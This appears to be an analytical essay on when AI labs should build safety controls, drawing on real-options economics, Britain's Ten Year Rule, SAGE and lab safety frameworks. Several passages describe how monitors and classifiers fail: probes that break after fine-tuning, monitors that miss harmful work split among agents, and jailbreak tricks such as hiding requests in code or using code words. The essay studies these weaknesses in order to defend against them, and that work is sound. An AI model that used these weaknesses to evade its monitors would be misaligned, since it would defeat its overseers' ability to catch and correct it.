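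Gordon raises another problem that considerably weakens the case for waiting. A company pays the full cost of its security, but some of the benefit goes to others on the same network, so it will spend too little from society's point of view. In the two-date example, suppose that outsiders bear 12 of the 20 lost in the unprotected year and the lab ignores their share. The lab's expected loss from waiting is then 0.5 × 8 = 4, which is less than the expected saving of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so it waits. If the lab counted everyone's losses, the expected loss would be 0.5 × 20 = 10, and it should build now. A real-options analysis that includes only the lab's own losses will therefore overstate the value of waiting.

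The usual argument for sharing information about breaches is that it makes companies less uncertain, and so gives them less reason to defer investing in security. But *Information sharing and deferral option in cybersecurity investment* (Cai and Zhao, 2023) found that companies in its model become more likely to defer if the shared information suggests a low benefit from investing, and less likely if it suggests a high one. That seems right for AI labs too. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its records, while a report that a feared attack had repeatedly failed would reasonably lead a lab to put off building a defence against it.

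### Waiting on a law and waiting on a control

Rinehart (2025) applies the same argument to AI policy in *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Rinehart argues that law's lag behind technology, a common complaint, isn't necessarily a problem. A regulator can wait to use its authority until it understands what needs regulating, and a premature law gives up that option. Meanwhile, existing law covers part of the gap. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection, product recalls and the courts.

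The argument for waiting is stronger for laws than for a lab's own controls. A law is hard to repeal, and companies across an industry spend money they can't recover to comply with it. If a lab's filter doesn't work, the lab can remove it the same afternoon. The sunk cost is much smaller, so the option to wait is worth less.

A lab also has less to fall back on than Congress does. If Congress waits, courts and agencies can still use existing law against harmful products, but a lab with no working barrier around an agent with a dangerous new ability can only stop the agent. Regulators can also watch a technology in public use before they act, whereas a lab needs its strongest controls before release.

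Rinehart also says little about how long a law takes. Legislators who wait for clear evidence still have to draft a bill, pass it and give agencies time to apply it. That delay is a lead time and belongs in D, so the value of waiting is smaller, even for laws, than Rinehart suggests. Rinehart also considers detection more important than prevention for existential risks, which supports early building at a lab, because a regulator or a lab that plans to wait and respond has to be able to see the problem when it comes.

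### When the harm can't be undone either

Economists developed part of this theory to argue for caution about environmental damage. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land whose future value is unknown. Preserved land can still be developed later, but development can't be undone. The benefits of development therefore have to exceed its costs by enough to make up for losing the option to preserve the land. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year, and showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will take irreversible steps too readily.

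McDonald and Siegel opened their 1982 paper with such a case, a canal through the Everglades, the wetlands of southern Florida. Building the canal would permanently damage the ecology, while postponing it would lose only time.

The economics of factories and the economics of wetlands use the same mathematics but have opposite implications for a lab. The lab should hesitate to pay for a control if that step is irreversible, and hesitate to run a dangerous agent without the control if that step is irreversible. Both steps can be irreversible, so the lab has to compare them.

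The two-date rule can account for sunk costs if both sides count only what the lab can't get back. K is the cost of the control after resale and reuse, and D should be the loss from the unprotected period after any repair. If the lab loses 20 while unprotected but can later recover 15, D is 5. The rule then compares 2.5 with a K of 5, and the lab should wait. If the lab can't repair any of the damage, the rule compares 10 with 5, and the lab should build. A lab can repair the leak of a password by changing it, but it can't undo the theft of model weights.

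Pindyck later examined both kinds of irreversibility for pollution in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000). A policy to cut emissions imposes sunk costs on society, which is a reason to delay it, but the pollution may stay for centuries, which favors acting sooner. In Pindyck's model, greater uncertainty still raises the threshold for acting, because adopting the policy permanently commits society to the cost of lower emissions, whereas a short delay adds only the emissions from that period.

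This result is a fair argument for a lab to wait, because it shows that the risk of irreversible harm doesn't always justify acting early, but it depends on harm that builds up gradually. Carbon emissions fit that condition because another month of them adds little to a large existing stock. But a thief could take all of a lab's poorly protected weights in a month, so keeping the delay short doesn't limit the loss.

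A lab that can't tell which irreversible mistake is worse can avoid both for a while by halting the dangerous work and postponing the control. If pausing costs $10 million a month, as in the invented example, a two-month pause to learn more costs $20 million, which may be worth spending before starting a $100 million project. The pause is a poor bargain if the lab then builds the control anyway and needs 18 months to do it, because the work stays halted for 20 months at a cost of $200 million.

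## Whether warning comes early enough to act on

A lab that postpones a control is counting on some sign, such as a test score, to show that the capability is near while there is still time to build. The warning time, W, is the time between a reliable sign and the capability's arrival. If the lab starts building the day it sees the sign, then

$$\text{unprotected period} = \max(0,\; L - W).$$

If the warning time (W) is at least as long as the time needed to build the control (L), the lab can wait for the sign and still finish in time. But suppose the control takes 12 months to build and the sign comes 4 months before the capability. If the capability arrives on 1 December 2028, the lab sees the sign on 1 August 2028, finishes the control on 1 August 2029, and is unprotected for 8 months. If managers first spend two months arguing about whether the sign is real, the gap grows to 10 months.

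Even a short warning reduces the loss from waiting to build. In the earlier invented example, halted work costs $10 million a month, so four months' warning cuts that loss from $120 million to $80 million. But for a control with a sunk cost of $10 million, this raises the break-even probability only from 8% to 11%, so the lab should still build now unless it thinks the capability is less than 11% likely to arrive.

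### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a sign that appears when the capability isn't coming. It leads the lab to pay for a control it doesn't need, as the lab would have done by building at the start. In a miss, the capability arrives without a sign, and the lab may also be slow to notice the danger.

Let f be the chance of a false alarm if the capability isn't coming, and m the chance of a miss if it is. Let D₁ be the loss in the unprotected period when the sign appears and D₀ the loss when it doesn't. The two-date rule then says to build now if

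$$p\,[(1-m)D_1 + m D_0] > (1-p)(1-f)K.$$

Both errors weaken the case for waiting. Misses increase the expected loss on the left, and false alarms reduce the saving on the right.

Suppose K is $10 million, L is 12 months, and a lab that gets no sign takes three months to notice the capability, during which the expected harm is $30 million a month. A miss then costs $90 million in harm and $120 million in halted work. The table assumes no false alarms.

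| Miss rate | Build now if the chance of arrival exceeds (sign comes 12 months ahead) | Build now if the chance of arrival exceeds (sign comes 4 months ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Always wait | 11% |
| 5% | 49% | 10% |
| 20% | 19% | 9% |
| 50% | 9% | 6% |

Even a 5% miss rate makes a large difference with a full year's warning, but the miss rate hardly matters with four months' warning, because waiting is already a poor choice then. A 30% false-alarm rate would lower the 19% in the table to 14%.

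A lab can usually reduce misses by acting on weaker evidence, but this causes more false alarms. When the sign comes a year ahead, a miss costs $210 million in this example and a false alarm costs $10 million, so the lab should accept up to 21 extra false alarms to prevent one miss.

### Britain's Ten Year Rule

For more than a decade, Britain based its defence budgets on what was in effect an assumption that it would have enough warning to rearm before a great war. In August 1919, the government told the armed forces to draft their budget estimates as if the British Empire would fight no such war for ten years. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected that nobody could ever rule out war for the next ten years, and that it would be very dangerous to be nine and a half years away from being prepared.

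The original assumption would have run out in 1929. In 1928 Winston Churchill, who had suggested the rule and was now Chancellor of the Exchequer, persuaded the Cabinet to make it self-renewing. The ten years now restarted every day unless ministers decided otherwise, so the assumed earliest date for a war moved back one day each day. A lab does the same if it keeps saying a capability is two years away without checking.

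Britain's annual defence spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £102 million in 1932. In April 1931, the head of the navy, Sir Frederick Field, reported that no port in the Empire was adequately defended. That year the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, wanted to drop the Ten Year Rule, under which defence planners assumed that Britain would not fight a major war for ten years, but the Foreign Secretary successfully opposed him. Japan then invaded Manchuria, and the Cabinet abandoned the rule on 23 March 1932, while warning that this did not justify higher spending during the Depression. Britain began rearming only in 1934, roughly two years later. War came in September 1939, about seven and a half years after the Cabinet dropped the rule.

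The years of low spending also made the lead time longer. Firms that built warships, heavy guns and armour plate had few orders, so they closed plants and lost skilled workers. When spending rose again, shortages of skilled labour and machine tools limited what could be built, and the navy ordered armour for some of its new aircraft carriers from Czechoslovakia. A lab that lets its security team shrink because it sees no immediate danger could have the same trouble rebuilding it.

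Historians disagree about how much of this the rule caused. Correlli Barnett thought it did great damage, while John Ferris argued that it influenced the armed forces' budgets in the early years much less than others had supposed. The spending figures partly support Ferris. About 87% of the fall had happened by 1921–22, when Britain was demobilising after the First World War and would have made large cuts anyway. Naval treaties also restricted shipbuilding, and the Treasury had reasons to economise unrelated to forecasts of war. The rule is easier to blame after 1928, when anyone who wanted to prepare had to overturn a standing assumption.

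### What the labs' frameworks require

Labs test their models against capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a lab's own policy requires stronger controls, rather than assuming a fixed number of safe years. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

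Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one for AI that automates research. For each, it gives Anthropic's own plan and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. At the research threshold, the industry recommendation includes security roughly in line with RAND's fourth level, while Anthropic's own plan includes finishing ambitious security research projects and keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development.

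Unlike the other three thresholds, which describe abilities a model already has, the research threshold can be triggered by a forecast. Anthropic counts it as met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models at "High", the level below "Critical". The April 2025 version did not specify safeguards for Critical models. It required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified them, which protects against the danger but causes delay. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and its model Astra was already close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

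Google DeepMind comes closest to requiring work before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Its Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests with an alert level set below each of these thresholds. In 2025, its model Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for one cybersecurity threshold but not the threshold itself, and the company said it was speeding up its work on safeguards.

### How much warning a safety margin gives

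Under Anthropic's first policy, tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below a dangerous threshold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.

That margin can be converted into months. In an example in the current policy, computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a sixfold margin would last

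$$12 \times \frac{\ln 6}{\ln 9} \approx 9.8 \text{ months}.$$

But a lab doesn't test continuously. If it tests only after each fourfold increase in effective compute, one model can fall just short of triggering the alarm, and by the next test the lab may be only a factor of 1.5 below the threshold, which leaves 2.2 months. If the pace of progress then doubled, as in Anthropic's research threshold, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and the warning would last between 1.1 and 4.9 months. All of these periods are too short for a control that takes a year to build.

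Anthropic dropped the sixfold requirement in October 2024. It admitted that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the margin, and that its techniques could not predict a margin with confidence. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months and has no numerical buffer. The company says in its policy that it might make sense for earlier or more easily measured thresholds to trigger less demanding versions of the research safeguards. Such thresholds would lengthen the warning time, but Anthropic has not added them.

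OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests how short the warning can be. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that preliminary evidence from the past several weeks suggested Astra might meet the Critical threshold. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did. The finding came weeks after the first evidence, and that gap probably overstates W, since the tests measured a model that already existed.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

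In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) controls before it had established that it needed them. The controls are meant mainly to stop people from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic had been building these safeguards since at least October 2024. Its plan then had four layers of protection against misuse: limits on who could use a model with reduced safeguards, filters to check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of the results, and a rapid response to new ways around the filters. The plan also listed security measures for the model weights, such as requiring more than one person to authorise access. Many of these measures were already in place.

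When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it activated the misuse protections and the stronger security measures. The misuse protections included filters for a narrow range of weapons-related requests, so most users would rarely notice them. The security measures included limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights, which would slow down anyone trying to steal them.

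Anthropic had clearly ruled out that any earlier model crossed the threshold. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model did cross it. Using this uncertainty as the trigger for protections risks false alarms in order to avoid misses. This was practical because the company had already done most of the work. If Anthropic had begun only when the test results became unclear, and had needed the seven months between the published plan and the release, it would have had to delay Opus 4 or release it without the protections.

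Eight days before the release, Anthropic also changed the standard itself, removing sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the weapons danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much. The argument is reasonable, but a change so close to the release makes it harder to judge whether Anthropic would have met the original standard in time.

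Anthropic has used the same approach since. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed its research threshold. In February 2026, it published the report for Opus 4.6 and said that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. A lab can write a report at short notice, so it can wait until it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it waited that long to start building a new secure cluster, the cluster would not be ready in time.

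### Which signs come first

The signs available to a lab differ in when they appear and in what they miss.

| Sign | When a lab can see it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Weak link to ability as methods improve |
| Pretraining loss | During the first stage of training | Misses skills learned in reinforcement learning |
| Capability tests | When there is a model to test | The ability may already exist |
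| Internal use | Weeks or months after staff start using the model | The ability, and perhaps some harm, comes first |

Training compute gives the most notice and is simple enough to write into law. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But in December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that, so a trigger set at 10²⁶ would have missed them.

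In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) writes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and argues that this is very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. Even so, a fixed compute limit misses more models as methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, a lab can match today's 10²⁶-operation model in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Lowering the limit to keep up would produce more false alarms. A lab planning its own controls has an easier job than a regulator, because it knows how efficient its methods are and can track effective compute instead.

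Pretraining loss reflects those gains in efficiency, so a METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a much better measure than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. Under such a limit, a lab wouldn't need warning, because it would hold back the capability until the control was ready. But a limit on loss would give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, as Lorica notes, and models could then gain dangerous skills without crossing the limit.

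Capability tests are more direct, but they give early warning only if they measure something easier than the dangerous ability, or if a lab uses the results to predict its next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, which would make such a prediction wrong. Test results are also less reliable when models can tell they are being tested.

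Although internal use is a late sign of the current model's capabilities, it may give early warning of what later models will do. If AI is speeding up a lab's research, every other capability will probably arrive sooner. Sarma and colleagues therefore call the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of this research AI performs, along with how well the lab oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power.

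Anthropic's record shows that this sign can come late too. In October 2026, the company warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had happened before. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) identified the addition by comparing versions of the filing. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

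METR, which reviewed the evidence and had access to the unredacted risk report, calculated from Anthropic's figures an acceleration of 1.97 times, just below the threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. If the July date is right, the determination came almost four months after the event, giving a warning time of about minus 4 months. A control with a 12-month lead time, started on 10 November, would then leave the lab unprotected for about 16 months.

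### Whether to fix the triggers in advance

A lab that commits in advance to act at a certain threshold makes the decision before it has a valuable new model waiting for release. It also spends less time debating the warning sign, and outsiders can check whether it kept its word. They lose that assurance if the lab can rewrite the commitment. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticised Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy for breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

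Sarma and colleagues doubt that fixed triggers work. AI has passed professional examinations and beaten tests that researchers expected to last for years, yet policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when they are reached, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Anthropic's research threshold fits this description. The company revised the definition in April and July 2026, saying the second time that it had proven difficult to make measurable. When it announced in November that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications".

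The labs' record is better than this suggests, though. Most of the milestones that Sarma and colleagues mention had no agreed response. When a lab had written one down, it sometimes acted, as Anthropic did with ASL-3 and OpenAI did when it slowed work on Astra. On 30 November, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, presents the company's recent steps as voluntary moves toward legislation that would apply to every lab.

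GovAI defends the February rewrite by arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. That is a fair point about promises to stop work, which are expensive to keep. A promise to start building a control costs much less, so a lab has less reason to break it. Labs could set fixed triggers for starting to build controls and leave more room for judgement about when to stop work.

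OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that a lab should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. This would reverse the default under the Ten Year Rule, which put the burden of justification on whoever wanted to prepare. It wouldn't shorten the time needed to develop slow controls.

For a control that takes a year or more, none of these signs reliably comes early enough, so the best trigger for starting is a date. Anthropic already sets some of its goals by date rather than waiting for a model to reach a threshold. In February 2026, it gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal system that could find ways around its filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It had only moderate confidence of succeeding, but it finished in about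 seven and a half months, on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

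## How controls built early become obsolete

A lab that starts a slow-to-build control on a fixed date, without waiting for a sign of danger, may finish it long before it is needed. In the meantime the control can become obsolete, meaning it still works as intended but has lost some or all of its usefulness.

A control built early can become obsolete in four ways. The threat can change, either because the attack that the control stops is no longer the main concern or because attackers find a way around it. The lab can change its models, agents or computers so that the control no longer fits them, although the danger remains. A new control can become available that protects at least as well and would cost less to build and run than the old one costs to run. Finally, a later model can be too capable for a control that was strong enough for an earlier one.

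A lab deciding whether to switch to a cheaper control should ignore what the old one cost to build, because that money is already spent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor costs $2 million a month to run, and a better one would cost $6 million to build and $0.5 million a month to run. Switching would save $1.5 million a month and recover the building cost in four months, even if the lab finished the old monitor last week.

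A control can also fail because the organisation neglects it. For example, an alarm may still be in place, but nobody has tested it for a year, and the people who knew how to respond to it have moved to other teams. Unlike the other kinds of failure, this is one the lab can prevent.

### SAGE and the arrival of missiles

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about three years earlier than American intelligence expected. It also had bombers that could reach the United States over the Arctic and fly low enough to pass under the existing radars. The United States responded by building SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network of hundreds of radars that sent data over telephone lines to computers. The computers tracked approaching bombers and guided fighters and anti-aircraft missiles towards them.

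Work on SAGE began in 1951. The first production computer went into operation in July 1958, and the full network in 1963, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT founded to develop the system. The Air Force's chief scientist expected the laboratory to need about 100 people and $2 million a year, but during the 1950s it had about 1,800 people and more than $20 million a year. The network cost $8 billion in 1964 dollars, according to the Computer History Museum's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998). Lincoln Laboratory says it cost more than the Manhattan Project.

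By 1960 there was little doubt that intercontinental missiles would be the main threat by the mid-1960s, according to *Peak Deployment*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. The SAGE air defence system could direct a fighter to a bomber but could not stop a missile. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, dates the completion of SAGE's basic network to December 1961. By about then, the Air Force had firm plans for running its air defences after an attack had destroyed SAGE.

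Some parts of the system did not last long. The SAGE centre at Minot, North Dakota, opened in June 1961 and closed in May 1963, partly because the command that ran America's bombers needed the base, according to FAS's *Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE)*. The Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radars across the Arctic, was last extended in October 1962, but by 1963 the military considered many of its radars unnecessary.

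Still, SAGE wasn't simply a mistake. Nobody could be sure in 1951 when missiles would replace bombers, and the first centres worked for several years while bombers were still a serious threat. The Soviet Union still had bombers afterwards, and, as Wainstein and colleagues explain, the remaining Arctic radars could discourage it from sending them ahead of its missiles. The money spent on the last centres is harder to defend, because by then the change in the threat was visible.

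The Pentagon did stop one part of the expansion, a set of underground-style "hardened" centres designed to survive an attack. Air Force headquarters approved the plan for them in February 1959. The Pentagon cut the number from ten to seven that June, and the Air Force cancelled them all in March 1960 after reviewers objected to the cost.

SAGE's technology outlasted its original purpose. Its engineers developed magnetic-core memory, which almost all computers used until 1974, and worked out much of the early practice of writing large programs. Its combination of radar and computers contributed to civilian air traffic control. The military also modified eight SAGE radars to detect missiles launched from submarines, although that system gave only three to seven minutes' warning and wasn't fully working until 1971.

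These benefits went largely to IBM, airlines and the public, so they don't show that SAGE was a good purchase for the Air Force. When a lab calculates a control's sunk cost, it should subtract only the value of what it can reuse itself.

SAGE also shows how hard it is to keep people alert for an attack that never comes. Some sites stayed in service until 1982, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. Operators described endless hours of boredom, and someone had pencilled "Don't you feel useless" on the back of small covers on the consoles. A lab's night shift, waiting for an agent to escape, could easily feel the same. Regular drills would give the staff something to do and test whether the alarm still works.

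### Buying too much before a design works

The US Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) wasted money for a different reason. The augmented-reality headset was supposed to display information in front of soldiers' eyes during close combat. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the Army has made three attempts since 2018, in a programme estimated to cost $1.8 billion, but none has given soldiers a usable system. The Army produced nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions, which fell short of what soldiers needed and will go into storage, though it may use some for testing. It is now planning a new programme to develop a replacement.

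These headsets had never been good enough, so strictly speaking they didn't become obsolete. The Army bought thousands before the technology was ready, when a few hundred would probably have revealed the same problems. A lab would make the same mistake if it bought a lot of specialized hardware for a new kind of monitor before anyone had shown that the monitor could catch a capable agent.

A lab can start developing a control early and still delay most of the spending. GAO found that leading companies save their largest investments until they have validated a design for a basic version of the product. A lab could test a small version of a monitor for a year and lose little if it doesn't work.

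A control can also be out of date by the time it is finished. The Pentagon fixes requirements years ahead, so engineers build for the threat and technology that officials expected at the start. GAO warns that a programme may therefore deliver a system that is already obsolete, a serious risk when delivery takes more than 12 years on average.

A control that takes a lab 18 months to build could also be outdated when it is finished. Suppose that in January 2027 a lab orders a monitor that examines one agent at a time. By July 2028, when the monitor is ready, most of the lab's agents may work in large teams, as OpenAI's 10,000 agents did on the Navier–Stokes problem. The monitor could pass every test in its specification and still miss a harmful task that the agents had divided among themselves, because no single agent's record would look suspicious.

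At least every six months, the companies that GAO studied reconsider what users need, what the product should do and when it should be ready. An 18-month project would have two such reviews before it finished. Reviewing the plan much more often could do harm, since frequent design changes were one reason the Navy's destroyers were late. The lab could review the requirements on set dates, or after testing each major new model, and leave the engineers alone in between.

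### A cheaper classifier after one year

Anthropic's safety classifiers, which filter weapons-related requests and answers, are an example of a control whose successor needs less compute. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. A year later, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the new system added about 1%.

The two percentages are for different models, so part of the fall could come from a change in how much computing power the model itself uses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the systems more directly and reports that the new one uses 3.5% as much computing power as the paper's own version of the previous one. That would reduce the original 23.7% overhead to about 0.8%, so the published figures are consistent.

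Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A linear probe, a very simple classifier, first reads the model's internal activity as the model writes. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial, the probe passed only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

The threat had also changed. Testers had learned to get past the old classifiers by scattering a harmful request through harmless-looking computer code, or by having the model use code words such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals. The new system reads the question and the answer together, which makes code words easier to spot. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the new system and 13 in 695,000 on the old one, so the new system had roughly a quarter as many per attempt.

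In hindsight, waiting would have saved Anthropic a lot of computing power, but it would have had to delay Claude Opus 4 or release it without these filters. It lost little of its original investment, because the new system reused the method for generating training examples. Testing the old classifiers also revealed the attacks that the new ones needed to stop.

Anthropic could also foresee the cheaper system. In 2025, it described a way to detect dangerous requests by reusing the model's own computations, which requires running one extra layer of the model. A lab that expects a successor this soon should still build the first version if it needs one, but should avoid long contracts or special hardware that only the first version can use.

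### Which controls last longest

The probe takes less compute than a classifier that reads only text, but it depends more heavily on a particular model. It reads that model's internal activity, so a lab needs a new probe when it replaces the model. A text-only classifier can guard several models, and Cunningham and colleagues tested theirs on different versions of Claude without expecting this to affect the comparison much.

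Even a modest change to the same model can break a probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested four monitors on two models under 12 kinds of update, without retraining the monitors. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run, did little damage, but fine-tuning, which trains the model further, often did a lot. Some monitors were seven times as fragile as others, and the one that detected private information was the most fragile. A broken probe still produces scores, so the lab may not notice that they have become unreliable.

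A change in how people use a model can also make a control obsolete. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. Training on long inputs would have been more than ten times as expensive, so they designed new probes that handle long inputs better. They also sent uncertain cases to a full language model, which is more expensive but adapts better to unfamiliar inputs. Google DeepMind has since used such probes in Gemini, although Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

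Controls outside the model should last longer. A network boundary blocks traffic between computers regardless of which model produced the traffic. An agent that doesn't have a database password can't use it to log in, however its developers trained the agent. Guards and locked rooms protect any model weights stored in the building.

Controls built early can become obsolete when a lab changes its tools, how it uses agents, or where it keeps its models. The software that enforces permissions may last for years, but the list of what each agent is allowed to do becomes outdated whenever the lab adds a tool. A boundary around a research cluster is of little use to employees whose agents need the internet, and a secure building no longer protects the lab's models once they have been moved elsewhere.

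In the table, the evidence for probes and text classifiers comes from experiments. The other placings are judgements based on how the controls work.

| Control | Likely useful life | What would make it obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of a model's internal activity | Short | Retraining or replacing the model |
| Monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning | Short to medium | Agents whose reasoning is harder to read |
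| Classifier that reads requests and answers | Medium | New ways to disguise a request |
| List of each agent's permissions | Short | New tools and tasks |
| Software that enforces permissions | Long | A new system for running agents |
| Network separation | Long | A new cluster, or work that needs the internet |
| Physical security | Long | Moving the weights to another site |

A control's short lifespan matters less if the control is easy to replace. Cunningham and colleagues found that about a quarter of their training data was enough to train a probe, so a lab can collect examples early and train a new probe for each model once the model exists. Physical security lasts longer, but putting it in the wrong place is a far more expensive mistake.

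An expensive upgrade is most wasteful when the thing being upgraded is about to be retired. According to the US Government Accountability Office, the US Navy spent $1.84 billion starting to modernise four cruisers, then disposed of them before they deployed. A lab could do the same on a smaller scale by spending months building a monitor for a model it plans to replace soon afterwards.

### What obsolescence does to the value of building early

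Suppose each control has a 3% chance of becoming obsolete in any month. The share still useful after t months is

$$S(t) = 0.97^t,$$

so 48% of controls are still useful after 24 months. The 3% is an invented figure.

This can be added to the earlier two-date example, in which a control costs 10, averts a loss of 30, and has a 50% chance of being needed in a year. As a simplification, assume that an obsolete control averts nothing and that the lab doesn't rebuild it. If x is the chance that the control is obsolete when the capability arrives, building now is worth

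$$0.5 \times 30 \times (1-x) - 10 = 5 - 15x.$$

Building now breaks even when x is one third. At 3% a month, x reaches one third after about 13 months. The capability in the example arrives after 12 months, when x is 31%, so building now is worth only 0.4 instead of 5.

The 13 months start when the lab fixes the design, because a control can become obsolete while engineers are still building it. If a control takes a year to build, 12 of those months have passed by the time it is ready.

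| Chance of obsolescence per month | Still useful after 12 months | Still useful after 24 months | Months until building now breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 94% | 89% | 81 |
| 1% | 89% | 79% | 40 |
| 3% | 69% | 48% | 13 |
| 6% | 48% | 23% | 7 |

A network boundary might belong near the top of this table and a probe near the bottom. But a constant monthly rate doesn't describe a probe well, because its chance of becoming obsolete is close to zero until the lab retrains the model, and then becomes high.

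An obsolete control often still averts some loss, as SAGE's continued use against bombers suggests. If it averts 40% of the loss rather than none, the break-even chance of obsolescence rises from 33% to 56%. At the same rate, the chance of obsolescence reaches 56% after about 27 months.

The assumption about rebuilding makes no difference in this example. A lab that finds its control obsolete when the capability arrives would lose 20 during the unprotected year and pay another 10 to rebuild, which cancels out the whole loss of 30. In cases where rebuilding is worthwhile, the earlier break-even rule needs only a small change. With S as the chance that the control is still useful when the capability arrives, and the other symbols as before, the lab should build now if

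$$p\,S > \frac{K}{K+D}.$$

If the break-even probability is 10%, a control with a 48% chance of still being useful is worth building now if the capability has more than a 21% chance of arriving.

Obsolescence does much less damage if the lab notices it before the capability arrives. Suppose a control has a 3% chance of becoming obsolete each month, the lab checks it monthly, and rebuilding it is quick and costs $10 million. The expected cost of keeping it current is then $0.3 million a month. In the earlier forecast with a median of 24 months, each month early cost $1 million and each month late cost $9 million. Raising the cost of being early to $1.3 million a month moves the best readiness date only from 11.2 months to 12.6 months. In this example, the risk of obsolescence is a poor reason to postpone the control by a year.

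That result depends on someone doing the checks. If there is also a 2% chance each month that the lab stops testing or staffing the control, the share of controls still useful after a year falls from 69% to 54%. Running a simulated attack after every major model update would catch both kinds of failure, and it takes little work compared with rebuilding a control in a hurry.

### Modular design and what it costs

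Engineers usually try to limit obsolescence with modular design. They divide a system into parts that connect in a standard way, so they can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. Anthropic's classifiers benefited from something like this. According to Cunningham and colleagues, updating the larger classifier alone cut its running cost by two-thirds, while much of the training process stayed the same.

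The same idea may work for probes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that compares a model's internal activity with the model's responses to a fixed set of prompts, rather than reading the activity directly. One experiment used 315 prompts. A new model's internal activity will be different, but the comparisons may stay similar enough for the lab to keep using the probe.

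Modularity costs money, since engineers have to design and test the connections as well as the parts. Suppose an ordinary control costs $10 million and has to be rebuilt completely if it becomes obsolete. A modular version costs $12 million, but replacing the outdated part costs only $3 million. With x as the chance of obsolescence, the expected costs are

$$\text{ordinary} = 10 + 10x, \qquad \text{modular} = 12 + 3x.$$

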